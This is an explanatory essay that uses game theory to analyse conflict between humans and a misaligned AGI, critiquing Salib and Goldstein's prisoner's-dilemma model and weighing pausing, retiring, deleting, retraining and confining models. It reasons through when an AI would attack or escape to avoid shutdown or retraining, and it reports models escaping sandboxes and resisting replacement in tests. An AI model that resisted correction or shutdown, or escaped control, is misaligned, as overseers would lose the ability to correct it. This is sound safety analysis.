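# Whether human–AI conflict is a prisoner's dilemma, a stag hunt or a deadlock

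## The question and the four payoffs

Game theory is the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Writers on AI safety use it to ask whether humans would end up fighting a misaligned AGI (artificial general intelligence), meaning an AI with broadly human-level abilities or better that pursues goals its makers do not want. Each side could try to permanently disable the other or leave it alone. Three standard games are the main candidates for describing this situation. In a prisoner's dilemma, both sides attack, although both would be better off at peace. In a stag hunt, each side attacks only if it distrusts the other. In a deadlock, at least one side prefers war to peace. The race between companies or states to build AI is a separate game, played among humans. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models it as a prisoner's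 dilemma between the United States and China. The essay *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* treats it as a stag hunt once the risk of losing control of the AI is high enough.

Conflict between humans and a misaligned AGI could begin with ordinary ownership. In the law review article *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) point out that an AI company may lawfully switch off, delete or retrain a program it owns. It also has a commercial reason to do so, because a system whose goals overlap with the owner's by forty percent is worth much less than a replacement whose goals overlap by eighty. Any of these measures would end the AI's pursuit of its goal. An AI that could not predict what other agents will do and plan around it would not see this coming, and its owners might easily switch it off. An AI capable of such strategic reasoning would expect the attempt and might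 take precautions, such as copying itself to computers its owners do not control. The owners can foresee those precautions too, which gives them a reason to act early. This could happen even if the AI is not conscious and hates no one.

Whether such mutual anticipation ends in a fight, and what could prevent one, depends on how each side ranks the possible outcomes. If each side would attack only because it expects an attack, reassurance can keep the peace. If attacking pays even against an opponent who is certain to stay peaceful, trust doesn't help, and someone has to change the payoffs. Salib and Goldstein propose to do this by giving AIs the right to make contracts and hold property, which would make peace worth more. If one side prefers war to peace, neither reassurance nor a modest change of incentives will work, because the two sides have no common interest in peace. In *Explaining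 Cooperation Under Anarchy*, an essay on relations between states, Oye (1985) reports the political scientist Harrison Wagner's advice to check first whether the parties to a conflict had any mutual interest in peace, and only then ask why they failed to realise it.

### Two moves, four outcomes

Each side can either attack or hold back. Attacking means making any move meant to permanently stop the other side from pursuing its goals. For humans, this includes shutting down, deleting or retraining the AI. Holding back means pursuing one's own goals without attacking. Each side chooses without knowing what the other has chosen. There are billions of humans, and there may be many AIs, but Salib and Goldstein treat each side as a single player, much as scholars of war treat a state.

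With two moves on each side there are four combinations, and each side can therefore end up with one of four payoffs:

- the strike payoff, T, if it attacks while the other holds back;
- the peace payoff, R, if both hold back;
- the war payoff, P, if both attack;
- the victim payoff, S, if it holds back while the other attacks.

The letters stand for temptation, reward, punishment and sucker, the usual names for these payoffs in game theory. Here is the table in its general form, with the human's payoff first in each cell and the AI's second.

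| | AI holds back | AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Humans hold back | R, R | S, T |
| Humans attack | T, S | P, P |

It helps to fill in all four cells before drawing any conclusion. Jervis's *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) reprints a 1903 British army memorandum on whether to build a railway near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. Its writer ranked three outcomes (only Britain builds, only Russia builds, both build), concluded that Britain would do better to build, and never mentioned the possibility that neither would. When that outcome is left out, an arms race looks like the only sensible course.

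A dominant move gives a side a higher payoff than the alternative, whatever the other side does. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of moves from which neither side gains by changing its own move alone. Finding one means checking, for each cell of the payoff table, whether either side would do better by switching while the other's move stays the same. Only the order of a side's payoffs matters for finding dominant moves and equilibria, so a payoff of 3 against 2 is equivalent to 5,000 against 3,000.

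### The four games

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher discussed the prisoner's dilemma at the RAND Corporation in 1950, and Albert Tucker later supplied the story of the two prisoners. Each prisoner can confess or stay silent. Whatever the other does, each gets a lighter sentence by confessing, yet both would serve less time if both stayed silent than if both confessed. The payoffs rank T > R > P > S. *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020) gives a small set of numbers for the game, adapted here to humans and an AI.

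| Prisoner's dilemma | AI holds back | AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Humans hold back | −1, −1 | −3, 0 |
| Humans attack | 0, −3 | −2, −2 |

If the AI holds back, humans get −1 by holding back too and 0 by attacking. If the AI attacks, humans get −3 by holding back and −2 by fighting. Attacking is better for humans in both cases, so it is their dominant move, and since the table is symmetric it is the AI's as well. War is the only equilibrium, and it leaves each side with −2 where peace would have given −1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* points out that a player needs to know only its own payoffs to reach this result. This matters for the human–AI case because even perfect proof of the other side's good intentions would not change the best move, since attacking a peaceful opponent gives the highest payoff.

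When the same players meet repeatedly, a prisoner's dilemma can still end in cooperation, since each can punish the other next time. This seems less likely to work in a human–AI conflict, because an attack that permanently disables the other side leaves it unable to punish the attacker.

The stag hunt comes from a passage in Rousseau. Hunters who stay at their posts together will catch a stag, but a hunter who doubts the others does better to chase a hare. A game is a stag hunt when R is above T, P is above S, and peace is better than war.

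| Stag hunt | AI holds back | AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Humans hold back | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| Humans attack | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the AI holds back, humans get 3 by holding back and 2 by attacking. If the AI attacks, humans get 0 by holding back and 1 by fighting. The best reply is to copy the other side, so neither move is dominant. The two equilibria in which each side settles on one move are peace and war, and both sides prefer peace. They can still end up at war. Jervis lists reasons why a hunter might expect others to abandon a prize they all want: another hunter may not understand the situation, may not control his impulses when a rabbit runs past, or may himself suspect that someone in the group is unreliable. Voicing such doubts gives everyone else a reason to expect desertion.

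Deadlock has the ranking T > P > R > S, such as T = 3, P = 2, R = 1 and S = 0. In Oye's example, the United States and the Soviet Union both prefer an arms race to arms control.

| Deadlock | AI holds back | AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Humans hold back | 1, 1 | 0, 3 |
| Humans attack | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Attack is again dominant (3 beats 1, and 2 beats 0), and war is again the only equilibrium, but neither side has reason to regret it, because war gives each 2 and peace would have given 1. Someone who saw only the fighting could not tell a deadlock from a prisoner's dilemma, because the two differ only in how the sides value a peace that never happened. This is why Wagner's advice is hard to follow and why the preference between war and peace needs a separate test.

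In chicken, two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses face. The ranking is T > R > S > P, because each driver most wants to go straight while the other swerves, but would rather swerve than crash. In Clifton's table, the crash has a very low payoff.

| Chicken | AI holds back | AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Humans hold back | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| Humans attack | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

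Humans do better to attack an AI that holds back (1 against 0) and to hold back against an AI that attacks (−1 against −10). Each side's best reply is the opposite of the other's move, so in the two pure-strategy equilibria one side attacks and the other holds back. There is also a mixed equilibrium, in which each side chooses at random and, with these payoffs, holds back 90% of the time. Either move then has an expected payoff of −0.1, and war breaks out 1% of the time. Chicken fits the human–AI case only if a side would rather suffer permanent defeat than fight a war it might win, which seems unlikely unless the war would ruin nearly everything that side cares about.

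### Greed and fear

Two differences between payoffs account for most of the contrast between these games. Greed is T − R, the gain from attacking a peaceful opponent. Fear is P − S, the loss from holding back against an attacker. These terms describe only payoffs, as *Greed and Fear in Network Reciprocity* makes explicit, so they can be applied to an AI without assuming it has emotions. The same article adds a third quantity, R − P, the value of mutual cooperation over mutual defection, which distinguishes deadlock from the other games. The differences for the four tables above are as follows.

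| Game | Greed (T − R) | Fear (P − S) | Peace over war (R − P) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Stag hunt | −1 | 1 | 2 |
| Deadlock | 2 | 2 | −1 |
| Chicken | 1 | −9 | 10 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, each side has both motives, greed and fear, which Jervis describes as "offensive as well as defensive incentives to defect". Only fear is present in the stag hunt and only greed in chicken. In deadlock, each side has both motives and also prefers war to peace. If a side has neither motive, holding back is its dominant move, a case Oye calls harmony.

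Distinguishing these motives shows which measures could help. Jervis names three kinds of change that make cooperation more likely: raising the payoff from peace or reducing the victim's losses, reducing the gains from a successful strike or lowering the payoff from war, and raising each side's expectation that the other will cooperate. Reducing the victim's losses eases fear but not greed. Raising expectations works only where greed is absent, because a greedy side becomes more eager to strike when it is more confident that its opponent will be peaceful.

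### When the two sides rank outcomes differently

All the tables so far are symmetric, but humans and a misaligned AGI may rank the outcomes differently because they want different things and have different weaknesses. Salib and Goldstein concede in a footnote that humans' larger initial stock of resources might lower the AI's payoff when it holds back and humans attack. Each side therefore needs its own ranking, and combining two different rankings can produce results that neither suggests alone. For example, humans might have the stag hunt payoffs above while the AI ranks the outcomes as in a prisoner's dilemma, with T = 3, R = 2, P = 1 and S = 0.

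| Mixed case | AI holds back | AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Humans hold back | 3, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Humans attack | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Humans would keep the peace with a peaceful AI. But the AI does better by attacking whatever humans do, and humans who know this will attack too, since war gives them 1 and submission gives them 0. War is the only equilibrium even though peace is better for both. So greed on one side is enough to cause war, provided the other side knows about it and prefers war to submission. If humans preferred submission, as in chicken, they would give way and the AI would take control without a fight. In Oye's usage, a deadlock also requires only one side to prefer war to peace.

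Published models assume different rankings of the payoffs. Salib and Goldstein choose payoffs that form a prisoner's dilemma, but they accept that others could model the same situation as a stag hunt or as chicken. They choose the prisoner's dilemma because it is a broadly applicable model of life without effective law and because it is the hardest of these games to resolve. The second reason justifies using it to test a remedy against the worst case, but it is not evidence that human–AI conflict actually has those payoffs.

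Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, does not settle on one game, because he thinks the answer depends on the AI's own stakes. He compares what an AI would gain by seizing control immediately with what it would gain by continuing under human control at a constant risk of shutdown. If the AI loses nothing by seizing control, he argues, no peaceful equilibrium is stable, because humans who see this will move first. If it would lose, peace can be an equilibrium. His measure resembles greed but includes the risk of shutdown, so it combines the two motives in one number. Saklakov expects the condition for peace to hold mainly for AIs that humans have aligned well or constrained enough, so his view of misaligned systems is closer to Salib and Goldstein's than the difference between their models suggests.

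### How powerful the AI must be

These games apply only if both sides have a real choice, so Salib and Goldstein sort AI systems into three bands of power. Humans can reliably control low-power systems no matter how far the interests of the two diverge. High-power systems could reliably overpower humanity if they chose to, and may neither need anything from humans nor run any risk in attacking them. Moderate-power systems fall in a wide band between these, roughly human-level with large error bars on both sides. They have some chance of escaping or ending human control, but all-out conflict could also destroy them.

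They model the middle band of AI capability because it is the one that law can affect. Weaker systems pose too little threat to worry about, and little can be done about stronger ones. An AI in the low band would gain almost nothing by striking, since its attack would fail. One in the high band has little to fear from war, so its choice hardly depends on what humans do. The middle band is also broader than it may sound. A system somewhat less intelligent than a person could still belong there, since it can copy itself instantly and work around the clock, and even a superintelligent AI might belong there if it still benefited enough from trade with humans.

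Salib and Goldstein place present systems in the low band because a model such as GPT-4 can be "turned off instantly". *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) describes a second breakout from a restricted environment in September 2026. Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that the automatic shutdown failed and the model ran for two and a half hours after monitoring had flagged it. OpenAI did stop the run, so the low band still looks right for now, but "instantly" no longer looks accurate.

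## The published model that finds a prisoner's dilemma

For AIs in the middle band of power, Salib and Goldstein assign a number to each of the four outcomes. They call the situation the "state of nature", Hobbes and Locke's term for life without government, because an AI that is somebody's property has no legal protection against its owner. The numbers are the same in the 2024 working paper and the version published in the *Virginia Law Review* in 2026.

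| State of nature | AI holds back | AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Humans hold back | 3000, 3000 | 0, 5000 |
| Humans attack | 5000, 0 | 1000, 1000 |

If the AI holds back, humans get 3000 by holding back too and 5000 by attacking. If the AI attacks, humans get nothing by holding back and 1000 by attacking. Humans do better by attacking in both cases, and because the table is symmetric, the same is true for the AI. Mutual attack is therefore the only equilibrium, and it gives each side 1000 instead of the 3000 it would get from peace.

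Salib and Goldstein introduce the model by writing that mutual conflict is the worst possible result for everyone involved, but in their table each side does worst when it holds back while the other attacks, which gives it a payoff of 0. War does have the lowest combined payoff, 2000, compared with 5000 after a one-sided attack and 6000 at peace. If war were the worst outcome for each side, the game would be chicken, and a side that expected an attack would do better to hold back than to fight.

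### The assumptions behind the numbers

Salib and Goldstein say that the exact numbers don't matter, only how they compare with one another. Four assumptions lie behind the comparison:

- An attack can pay, because a successful attacker can use the resources that the other side would have consumed.
- Attacks have costs. Weapons use up resources, fighting destroys some of what the attacker hopes to seize, and a counterattack may harm or destroy the attacker.
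- Offence has the advantage, so it is better to attack than to be attacked and have to defend.
- A mutual attack destroys more than a one-sided one, because the damage and the risk of destruction are greater when both sides have invested in offensive force.

In this model, attacking is advantageous because humans and the AI compete for resources. A company gets nothing from computing time that a misaligned AI spends on its own goal, and the AI gets nothing from resources that humans spend on theirs.

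The model also treats every attack as an attempt to finish off the other side. Salib and Goldstein argue that a limited attack would be a mistake because the victim could regroup and strike back. An AI that killed only the chief executive who tried to shut it down would face reprisals from a much larger group of people, and humans who disabled a misaligned AI for a while should expect the same from the AI. So each side attacks as hard as it can, and the winner controls everything that survives, which is why the victim's payoff is 0. Salib and Goldstein concede in a footnote that the argument weakens if either side could not credibly threaten a devastating second strike. An attacker with no reprisal to fear could safely make a limited attack, but the model's two-move table doesn't include that option.

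They have separate reasons for treating each side as one player. Copies of one AI system that share the same goals and can coordinate would act as a single decision-maker, and the first AGI might also draw investment away from rivals. They therefore suggest that a single AI player may not be a simplification. The human side is many people, but the law coordinates them, since police and courts back an owner who wants to shut down a program. Salib told Filan (2025), in episode 44 of the AXRP podcast, that "law lets Sam Altman's payoffs determine what all humans do", at least to a first approximation (Altman runs OpenAI). The owner keeps most of the benefit of a shutdown, while the risk of retaliation falls on anyone the AI expects to take the owner's side. The human payoffs in the table are therefore closer to those of an AI company than to an average over humanity.

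### Rebuilding the table from its parts

Salib and Goldstein do not derive their four numbers from anything more basic. It is possible to rebuild them, though, from six quantities that a reader can dispute one at a time:

- W, the total stakes, meaning everything the two sides would have between them at peace;
- s, the share of W that a side has at peace;
- π, the chance that a surprise strike succeeds;
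- d, the fraction of W that a one-sided attack destroys;
- q, a side's chance of winning a war;
- e, the fraction of W that a war destroys.

The four payoffs are then:

- strike payoff: T = πW(1 − d)
- peace payoff: R = sW
- war payoff: P = qW(1 − e)
- victim payoff: S = 0

The published table follows if W is 6000, the two sides split it evenly in peace (s = 1/2), a surprise strike always works (π = 1) and destroys a sixth of the stakes (d = 1/6), and a war destroys two thirds of them (e = 2/3) with each side equally likely to win (q = 1/2). A strike then yields 6000 × 5/6 = 5000, peace yields 6000 × 1/2 = 3000, and war yields 1/2 × 6000 × 1/3 = 1000.

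These formulas stay close to the authors' reasoning. When Filan asked Salib to describe the peaceful outcome, he described a fixed amount of resources that the two sides divide roughly in half, with each going its own way. The war formula also matches a hypothetical calculation later in the article, where war destroys 20% of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning, so war is worth 40% of the total to each. That war is far less destructive than the one in the table. With e = 0.2, the war payoff rises from 1000 to 2400. The game is still a prisoner's dilemma, but war now leaves each side only 600 worse off than peace.

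Writing the payoffs this way shows which comparisons decide the game. Greed (T above R) requires π(1 − d) to be larger than s. A side prefers peace to war if s is larger than q(1 − e). Fear (P above S) is present whenever a side has any chance of winning a war that leaves something to win. The total W appears in every payoff and cancels out, so nobody needs to estimate it. A side therefore has the prisoner's dilemma ranking when

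q(1 − e) < s < π(1 − d).

With the published numbers this becomes 1/6 < 1/2 < 5/6. If the other quantities stay fixed, a side could have anything between a sixth and five sixths of the stakes at peace and still rank the outcomes as in a prisoner's dilemma. This wide margin counts in the model's favour.

The four stated assumptions are not enough to produce this ranking, however. Suppose a one-sided attack destroys three fifths of the stakes instead of a sixth. All four assumptions still hold: the attacker gains something (2400), the attack is costly, attacking is better than being attacked (2400 against 0), and a war destroys more (two thirds). But the strike payoff is now below the peace payoff of 3000, so the game is a stag hunt. The prisoner's dilemma also requires that a successful strike leave the attacker with more than it would have had at peace. The figure of 5000 includes this assumption,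 and the authors support it only with the general point that attackers can seize resources.

### Changing one number at a time

Each of the other games is one change away from the published table.

| Change to the published numbers | T | R | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 5000 | 3000 | 1000 | 0 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| A one-sided attack destroys 3/5 of the stakes, not 1/6 | 2400 | 3000 | 1000 | 0 | Stag hunt |
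| The victim keeps 1500 that the attacker would have taken | 3500 | 3000 | 1000 | 1500 | Chicken |
| One side's share at peace is 1/10, not 1/2 | 5000 | 600 | 1000 | 0 | Deadlock for that side |

A player's payoffs become those of a stag hunt when the strike payoff falls below 3000. This happens if a one-sided attack destroys more than half the stakes, or if a strike that destroys only a sixth works less than 60% of the time. Some of the defensive measures that Salib and Goldstein sketch would push an AI's payoffs in this direction. A system that cripples the production of advanced AI chips in an emergency might harm an AI much more than humans, which would raise d for the AI. An off switch that works only some of the time would lower π. Salib and Goldstein present both as ways of keeping conflict damaging, but a large enough effect would also remove the AI's greed.

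Raising the peace payoff could do the same, but dividing the existing stakes differently would not be enough. A strike yields five sixths of the stakes, so a side stops being greedy only if it has more than that at peace, and both sides cannot. For both sides to do better at peace than by striking, the total at peace would have to grow from 6000 to more than 10,000. This helps explain why Salib and Goldstein rely on trade, which creates new wealth, and think little of legal protections that only transfer existing wealth from humans to AIs.

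The formulas give the victim nothing even when a strike fails, which is exact only if strikes always succeed. When strikes can fail, the game depends on what happens after a failure as well as on how often strikes succeed. If a failed strike starts the war in the published table, worth 1000 to each side, then a strike that works 40% of the time is worth 2600 to the attacker and leaves the victim with an expected 600, which is still a stag hunt. If a failed strike instead destroys the attacker and leaves the victim with everything that survives, a strike that works 70% of the time is worth 3500 to the attacker and 1500 to the victim, which is chicken. At 50%, both payoffs are 2500, and holding back becomes the dominant move for both sides.

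The game would become chicken if a side did better by submitting to an attack than by fighting back. In the model, the victim gets 0 and war gives each side 1000, so either war would have to leave a side with less than 0 or the victim would have to keep more than 1000. Salib and Goldstein build a case of the second kind when they consider giving AIs a right not to be deleted or retrained. Humans still make the AI work for them, but the AI gets 1500 when it obeys, and the humans' payoff drops from 5000 to 3500. The AI now ranks the outcomes as in chicken, while humans still rank them as in a prisoner's dilemma. In the only equilibrium, humans exploit the AI and the AI puts up with it.

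They then check how fragile this result is by lowering the strike payoff from 5000 to 3999, which corresponds to a one-sided attack that destroys about a third of the stakes. The arrangement collapses because the AI needs more than 1000 to prefer obeying, humans need more than 3000 to prefer exploiting the AI over leaving it alone, and 3999 is too little for both. The original game remains a prisoner's dilemma, so they conclude that their arguments about catastrophic risk still hold. But they were testing the proposed rights, and they cut the strike payoff by only a fifth. A cut of more than two fifths would turn the original game into a stag hunt.

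**Deadlock.** A side prefers war to peace when its chance of winning, q, times the fraction of the stakes that survives war, 1 − e, is larger than its share at peace, s. Starting from the published numbers, lowering s below a sixth would produce this preference, but changing only q or only e would not. A side certain to win would get only 2000 because war destroys so much, and a war that destroyed nothing would be worth 3000 to each side, the same as peace. An AI that expected a tenth of the stakes at peace would get 600, and would rather fight for an expected 1000. Humans with the other nine tenths would get 5400 at peace, more than the 5000 from a successful strike, so they would have the stag hunt ranking. War would still follow, because the AI would attack whatever humans did and humans would rather fight than be defeated.

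Changing two numbers together has the same effect. If one side had a 90% chance of winning a war that destroyed only a fifth of the stakes, war would be worth 4320 to it, against 3000 for peace. Filan described a similar case to Salib, in which one side knows it can win and would end up with both planets instead of one. Salib agreed that this is not a prisoner's dilemma, but added that a side can win and still lose so much in the war that it would have done better not to fight.

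Under these formulas, the two sides cannot both prefer war. Their shares at peace add up to W, while their war payoffs add up to W minus whatever the war destroys, so at least one of them must lose by fighting. This argument fails if a side values something besides resources, such as the other side's destruction. The bargaining model of war starts from the same sum. In that model, some peaceful division always leaves both sides better off than war would, so the outbreak of war needs a further explanation. Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, applies the model to AGI and argues that two such explanations are especially likely to apply. The first, that the sides cannot make binding promises, fits the prisoner's dilemma well. The second is that they misjudge each other, because AI capabilities are hard to measure, AI systems are hard to interpret, and humans and AIs analyse information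 differently. Misjudgment plays no role in the prisoner's dilemma, where each side would attack even if it knew everything about the other.

### How firmly the authors hold the model

Salib and Goldstein have softened their claim. In the abstract of their 2024 working paper, they wrote that humans and AIs "will be trapped in a prisoner's dilemma" by default. In a revised working paper that cites sources from early 2025, they changed this to "will likely be trapped", and the journal version keeps the new wording. They also changed the introduction, where the model now "suggests" the result instead of "shows" it. The table and the four assumptions did not change, so the added caution doesn't come from a new calculation. Readers who cite the paper for the view that conflict is inevitable are relying on the earlier wording.

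Both versions include the caveats about other possible games and about humans' larger initial resources. If those resources only lowered the AI's payoff when it holds back and humans attack, the game would still be a prisoner's dilemma. That payoff is already the AI's worst, and lowering it further gives the AI more reason to fear an attack. Unequal resources would matter more if they changed each side's share in peace or the odds of winning a war.

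One of the explanations given for the table also does not match it. In the 2024 introduction, Salib and Goldstein wrote that each side attacks "for fear of the other's expected maximal aggression", and admitted in a footnote that this slightly simplified the formal model. Fear alone gives a stag hunt. In their table, each side would attack even if it were certain that the other would not, because a strike is worth 2000 more than peace. The matching passage in the journal version omits the words about fear. This removes the mismatch there, but makes the case for a prisoner's dilemma depend more on the claim that seizing the other side's resources is worth more than sharing.

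To support their payoffs, Salib and Goldstein say that classic game-theoretic treatments of great-power conflict "look much the same", and cite the opening pages of Jervis's article. But Jervis begins with Rousseau's stag hunt, and observes that states can end up worse off even when all of them would like to keep things as they are. Those pages are at least as good evidence that fear can cause conflict as they are for a prisoner's dilemma. Wagner also disputes how well either game fits relations between states, arguing in *The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation* that both are usually inadequate models of the problem they are meant to explain. So Salib and Goldstein's claim that the prisoner's dilemma is broadly applicable gives only weak support for applying it to humans and AIs. Their 2024 justification, that it is the "most well-known and popular model", is weaker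 still.

Their other reason is that the prisoner's dilemma is the hardest of these problems to solve, because attack is dominant for both sides. Deadlock is harder, because attack is dominant there too and one side has nothing to gain from peace. In the example above, the AI with half the stakes at peace would keep its motive to strike first unless its peace payoff rose by more than 2000, and the AI with a tenth would need a rise of more than 4400. A remedy that works in a prisoner's dilemma could therefore still fail in a deadlock.

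A game's difficulty is not evidence that it applies. To conclude that conflict is likely, one has to show that at least one side would get more from a successful strike than from peace, and that the other side knows this and would rather fight than submit.

The assumption is cautious for someone designing incentives for peace, since a peace payoff high enough to stop a greedy side from attacking will also satisfy a side that is only afraid. But it is not cautious for someone deciding whether to attack, because humans who believe that attack is dominant will strike an AI that holds back. If the game is really the stag hunt in the table above, they will get 2400 when they could have had 3000. If the AI sees the attack coming and fights, each side will get 1000.

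## Deciding what counts as a human attack

In the published table, humans have one way to attack, which always leaves a peaceful AI with a payoff of 0. Salib and Goldstein group shutdown, retraining and total control under that single move because each would keep the AI from pursuing its goals. In practice, an AI company can pause a model, retire it but keep its weights (the numbers, learned in training, that make up the model), delete it, retrain it to pursue other goals, or confine it and keep using it. These measures take different amounts away from the AI, and some are much easier to reverse than others. If the AI's victim payoff depends on which measure humans use, the type of game may too.

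### What the owner may do

The owner's legal right to switch off, delete or retrain a program covers the other measures too. Salib and Goldstein describe ownership as a right to prompt, copy, constrain, modify, limit or destroy an AI system at will. They cite the legal scholar Lior Strahilevitz, who found that the law usually defers to owners who want to destroy their property. It sometimes ignores eccentric requests, but deleting an outdated program is hardly eccentric. The law also protects owners against interference, so an employee who copied a model to save it from deletion would probably be breaking the law.

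Without legal protection, the AI can neither object nor enforce a promise. A company may still restrict itself. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, an internal safety group at OpenAI may review decisions about models in development, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. But the company made these arrangements itself and can change them.

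### What each measure costs the AI

How much each of the five measures would harm an AI depends on what it wants. A goal-driven AI cares about some result in the world and values its survival only as a means to that result. Another might value survival for its own sake. An AI that cared about neither would lose nothing from any of the measures and would have no reason to resist them, so there would be no game to analyse. Real systems could fall between these types, but treating them separately makes the differences easier to see.

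**Pausing** stops a model's output and leaves the model unchanged. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes a central system for stopping research jobs, one of the company's safeguards between training and release. OpenAI's *Control Room* gives the delay as at most 35 seconds from the decision to intervene. The stop takes effect in the infrastructure that runs the models, so it works even if researchers did not build a stop function into their own programs. Model output also ends if the central system fails. The 35 seconds do not include the time needed to notice a problem or decide what to do. In the September breakout, 日本時事新聞 reports, monitoring detected the model's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, so most of the two-and-a-half-hour delay came after that.

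A pause by itself is not an attack, because an attack is meant to stop the other side for good and the owner can end a pause at any time. An AI that expects to resume unchanged loses only time, which matters to a goal-driven AI only if its goal cannot wait. But a pause also gives the owner a chance to do something more lasting. In July 2026 OpenAI paused staff access to a model designed for long-running tasks, after it had failed in ways that existing tests did not catch. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains that the company then used those failures to write new tests and improve the alignment of such models. Pauses can also grow longer. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning runs remained on hold after the two weeks were over. An AI that expects a pause to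 end in retraining has as much reason to resist the pause as the retraining, and less opportunity to resist once the pause has begun.

Companies usually **retire a commercial model but keep its weights**. When Salib and Goldstein say that humans can turn off GPT-4 instantly, they cite an OpenAI notice of 29 January 2026 about retiring GPT-4o and three other models from ChatGPT. Withdrawing a model from one product does not mean erasing it. According to Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), companies retire models because the cost and complexity of keeping them publicly available grow roughly in line with their number. Anthropic also promised there to preserve the weights of every model it releases publicly, and of every model in significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists. In August 2026, its developer documentation, *Model deprecations*,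 described this as a commitment to "long-term preservation" and added that Anthropic hopes to make past models publicly available again at some point.

Stored weights can raise the victim payoff above zero, but only if someone might run them again. Suppose an AI facing retirement thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that its owner will one day restart it on terms as good as peace, which is worth 3000 in the published table. Its victim payoff is then 300, less than the 1000 it expects from war, so it would rather fight than accept retirement. It would accept retirement only if it put the chance of a restart above one third. Anthropic has promised to keep the weights, but has only expressed a hope of making the models available again.

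Anthropic is also considering a more speculative step, giving past models some concrete means of pursuing their interests. That would matter more to a goal-driven AI than storage does, because stored weights do nothing to advance its goal. A smaller concession might be enough for an AI that wants to go on existing. In the LessWrong discussion *Anthropic commits to model weight preservation*, one commenter proposed restarting old models from time to time. Another objected that this would cost nearly as much as running them continuously, and was told that most of the cost comes from serving millions of users, so a monthly run would take very little computing. If that is right, an owner could cheaply give such an AI more than storage.

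There is little evidence about what existing models want from retirement. Anthropic interviews models before retiring them, and Claude Sonnet 3.6 expressed generally neutral views about its own retirement. It asked for a standard interview process and more support for users who had become attached to particular models. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* names Opus 3, retired on 5 January 2026, as the first model to go through the full process. Interviews are weak evidence of a system's goals, though, because a system that wanted to avoid scrutiny would also have reason to sound neutral.

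**Deletion** erases every copy of the weights, and nobody can undo it. It is the worst outcome for an AI that wants to go on existing. For a goal-driven AI, the loss depends on who else is working towards its goal, and deletion might even help if the successor has the same goal and is better at achieving it. The owner gains little by deleting a model instead of retiring it, because storing weights is cheap; Anthropic calls its commitment to preserve weights a "small and low-cost first step". An owner who is afraid of a model might still prefer to delete it, because someone could steal stored weights and run them.

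**Retraining** changes the weights to give the system other goals. The owner can reverse it only if they kept the earlier version. Salib and Goldstein treat it as equivalent to shutdown, but it can be worse for a goal-driven AI because it can turn the AI's abilities against its old goal. Suppose an AI wants as much mathematics done as possible. If the owner shuts it down, human mathematicians will carry on without it. If the owner retrains it to sell advertising, it might outbid the mathematicians for computing time. Less mathematics would then get done than if the AI had never existed, so if shutdown is worth 0 to the AI, this outcome is worth less than 0.

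This result has limits. An owner who changes only some of an AI's goals leaves it working towards the rest, which a deleted system could not do. An owner who deletes a model usually runs another one on the same computers, so the old goal may fare about as badly as it would after retraining. Retraining could still be worse for that goal, because the retrained system may know what its earlier version knew, such as where it had hidden copies of itself, and would now have reason to tell the owner. An AI that wants to go on existing might prefer retraining to deletion if it regards the retrained system as itself. If it does not, retraining would end its existence just as deletion would.

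**Confinement** leaves the model running but limits what it can reach. Since the July breakout, OpenAI has trained its frontier models without internet access, isolated by restricted permissions, virtual machines and a barrier around the whole computing cluster. The company uses its strongest models to look for ways out. Confinement is easy to reverse, and OpenAI loosens it when it gives a model to its staff, who use it with access to the internet, internal messages and source code. An AI that only wants to go on existing loses nothing by being confined. A goal-driven AI can do little for its goal while confined, but it keeps the goal and the chance to pursue it later.

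Salib and Goldstein count "total control" as an attack. If that includes ordinary confinement, AI companies already attack every frontier model they train, and the move "humans hold back" does not occur today. Salib and Goldstein can accept this, because they place present systems in the low band of power, where the game has not yet begun. But their peace payoff of 3000 is then for an arrangement that no company currently offers, in which an AI pursues its own goals with about half of all resources.

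### Whether routine replacement is an attack

Salib and Goldstein observe that every software company routinely replaces older, buggier versions of its products. A company would find it strange to call this an attack. But replacement leaves the old system unable to pursue its goals, so it counts as an attack if the effect is what matters. It doesn't count if an attack requires an intention to stop the other side from pursuing its goals, because the company only wants to save money or sell a better product.

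The payoffs are a better guide than the label to whether replacing an AI counts as an attack. The AI's best move depends on how much it would lose by being replaced, whatever the company intended. Each side's own ranking of the outcomes determines what it will do. Salib and Goldstein report that some models have acted in tests to avoid being replaced or retrained, as does Anthropic.

Trouble can start when the two sides describe the same act differently. Suppose humans schedule an AI's retirement, regard this as maintenance, and believe they are holding back. The AI regards it as an attack and fights, because it would get 0 by accepting and 1000 by fighting. The humans see an unprovoked strike and conclude that the AI is greedy. But it may have acted only out of fear, and would have held back if it had expected to keep running.

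A fixed schedule also removes the uncertainty of a stag hunt. If the AI knows that the company will replace it next year however it behaves, it only has to compare its victim payoff with its war payoff. Making replacement less bad for the AI would help, but telling it that humans are peaceful would not, since they intend to replace it anyway.

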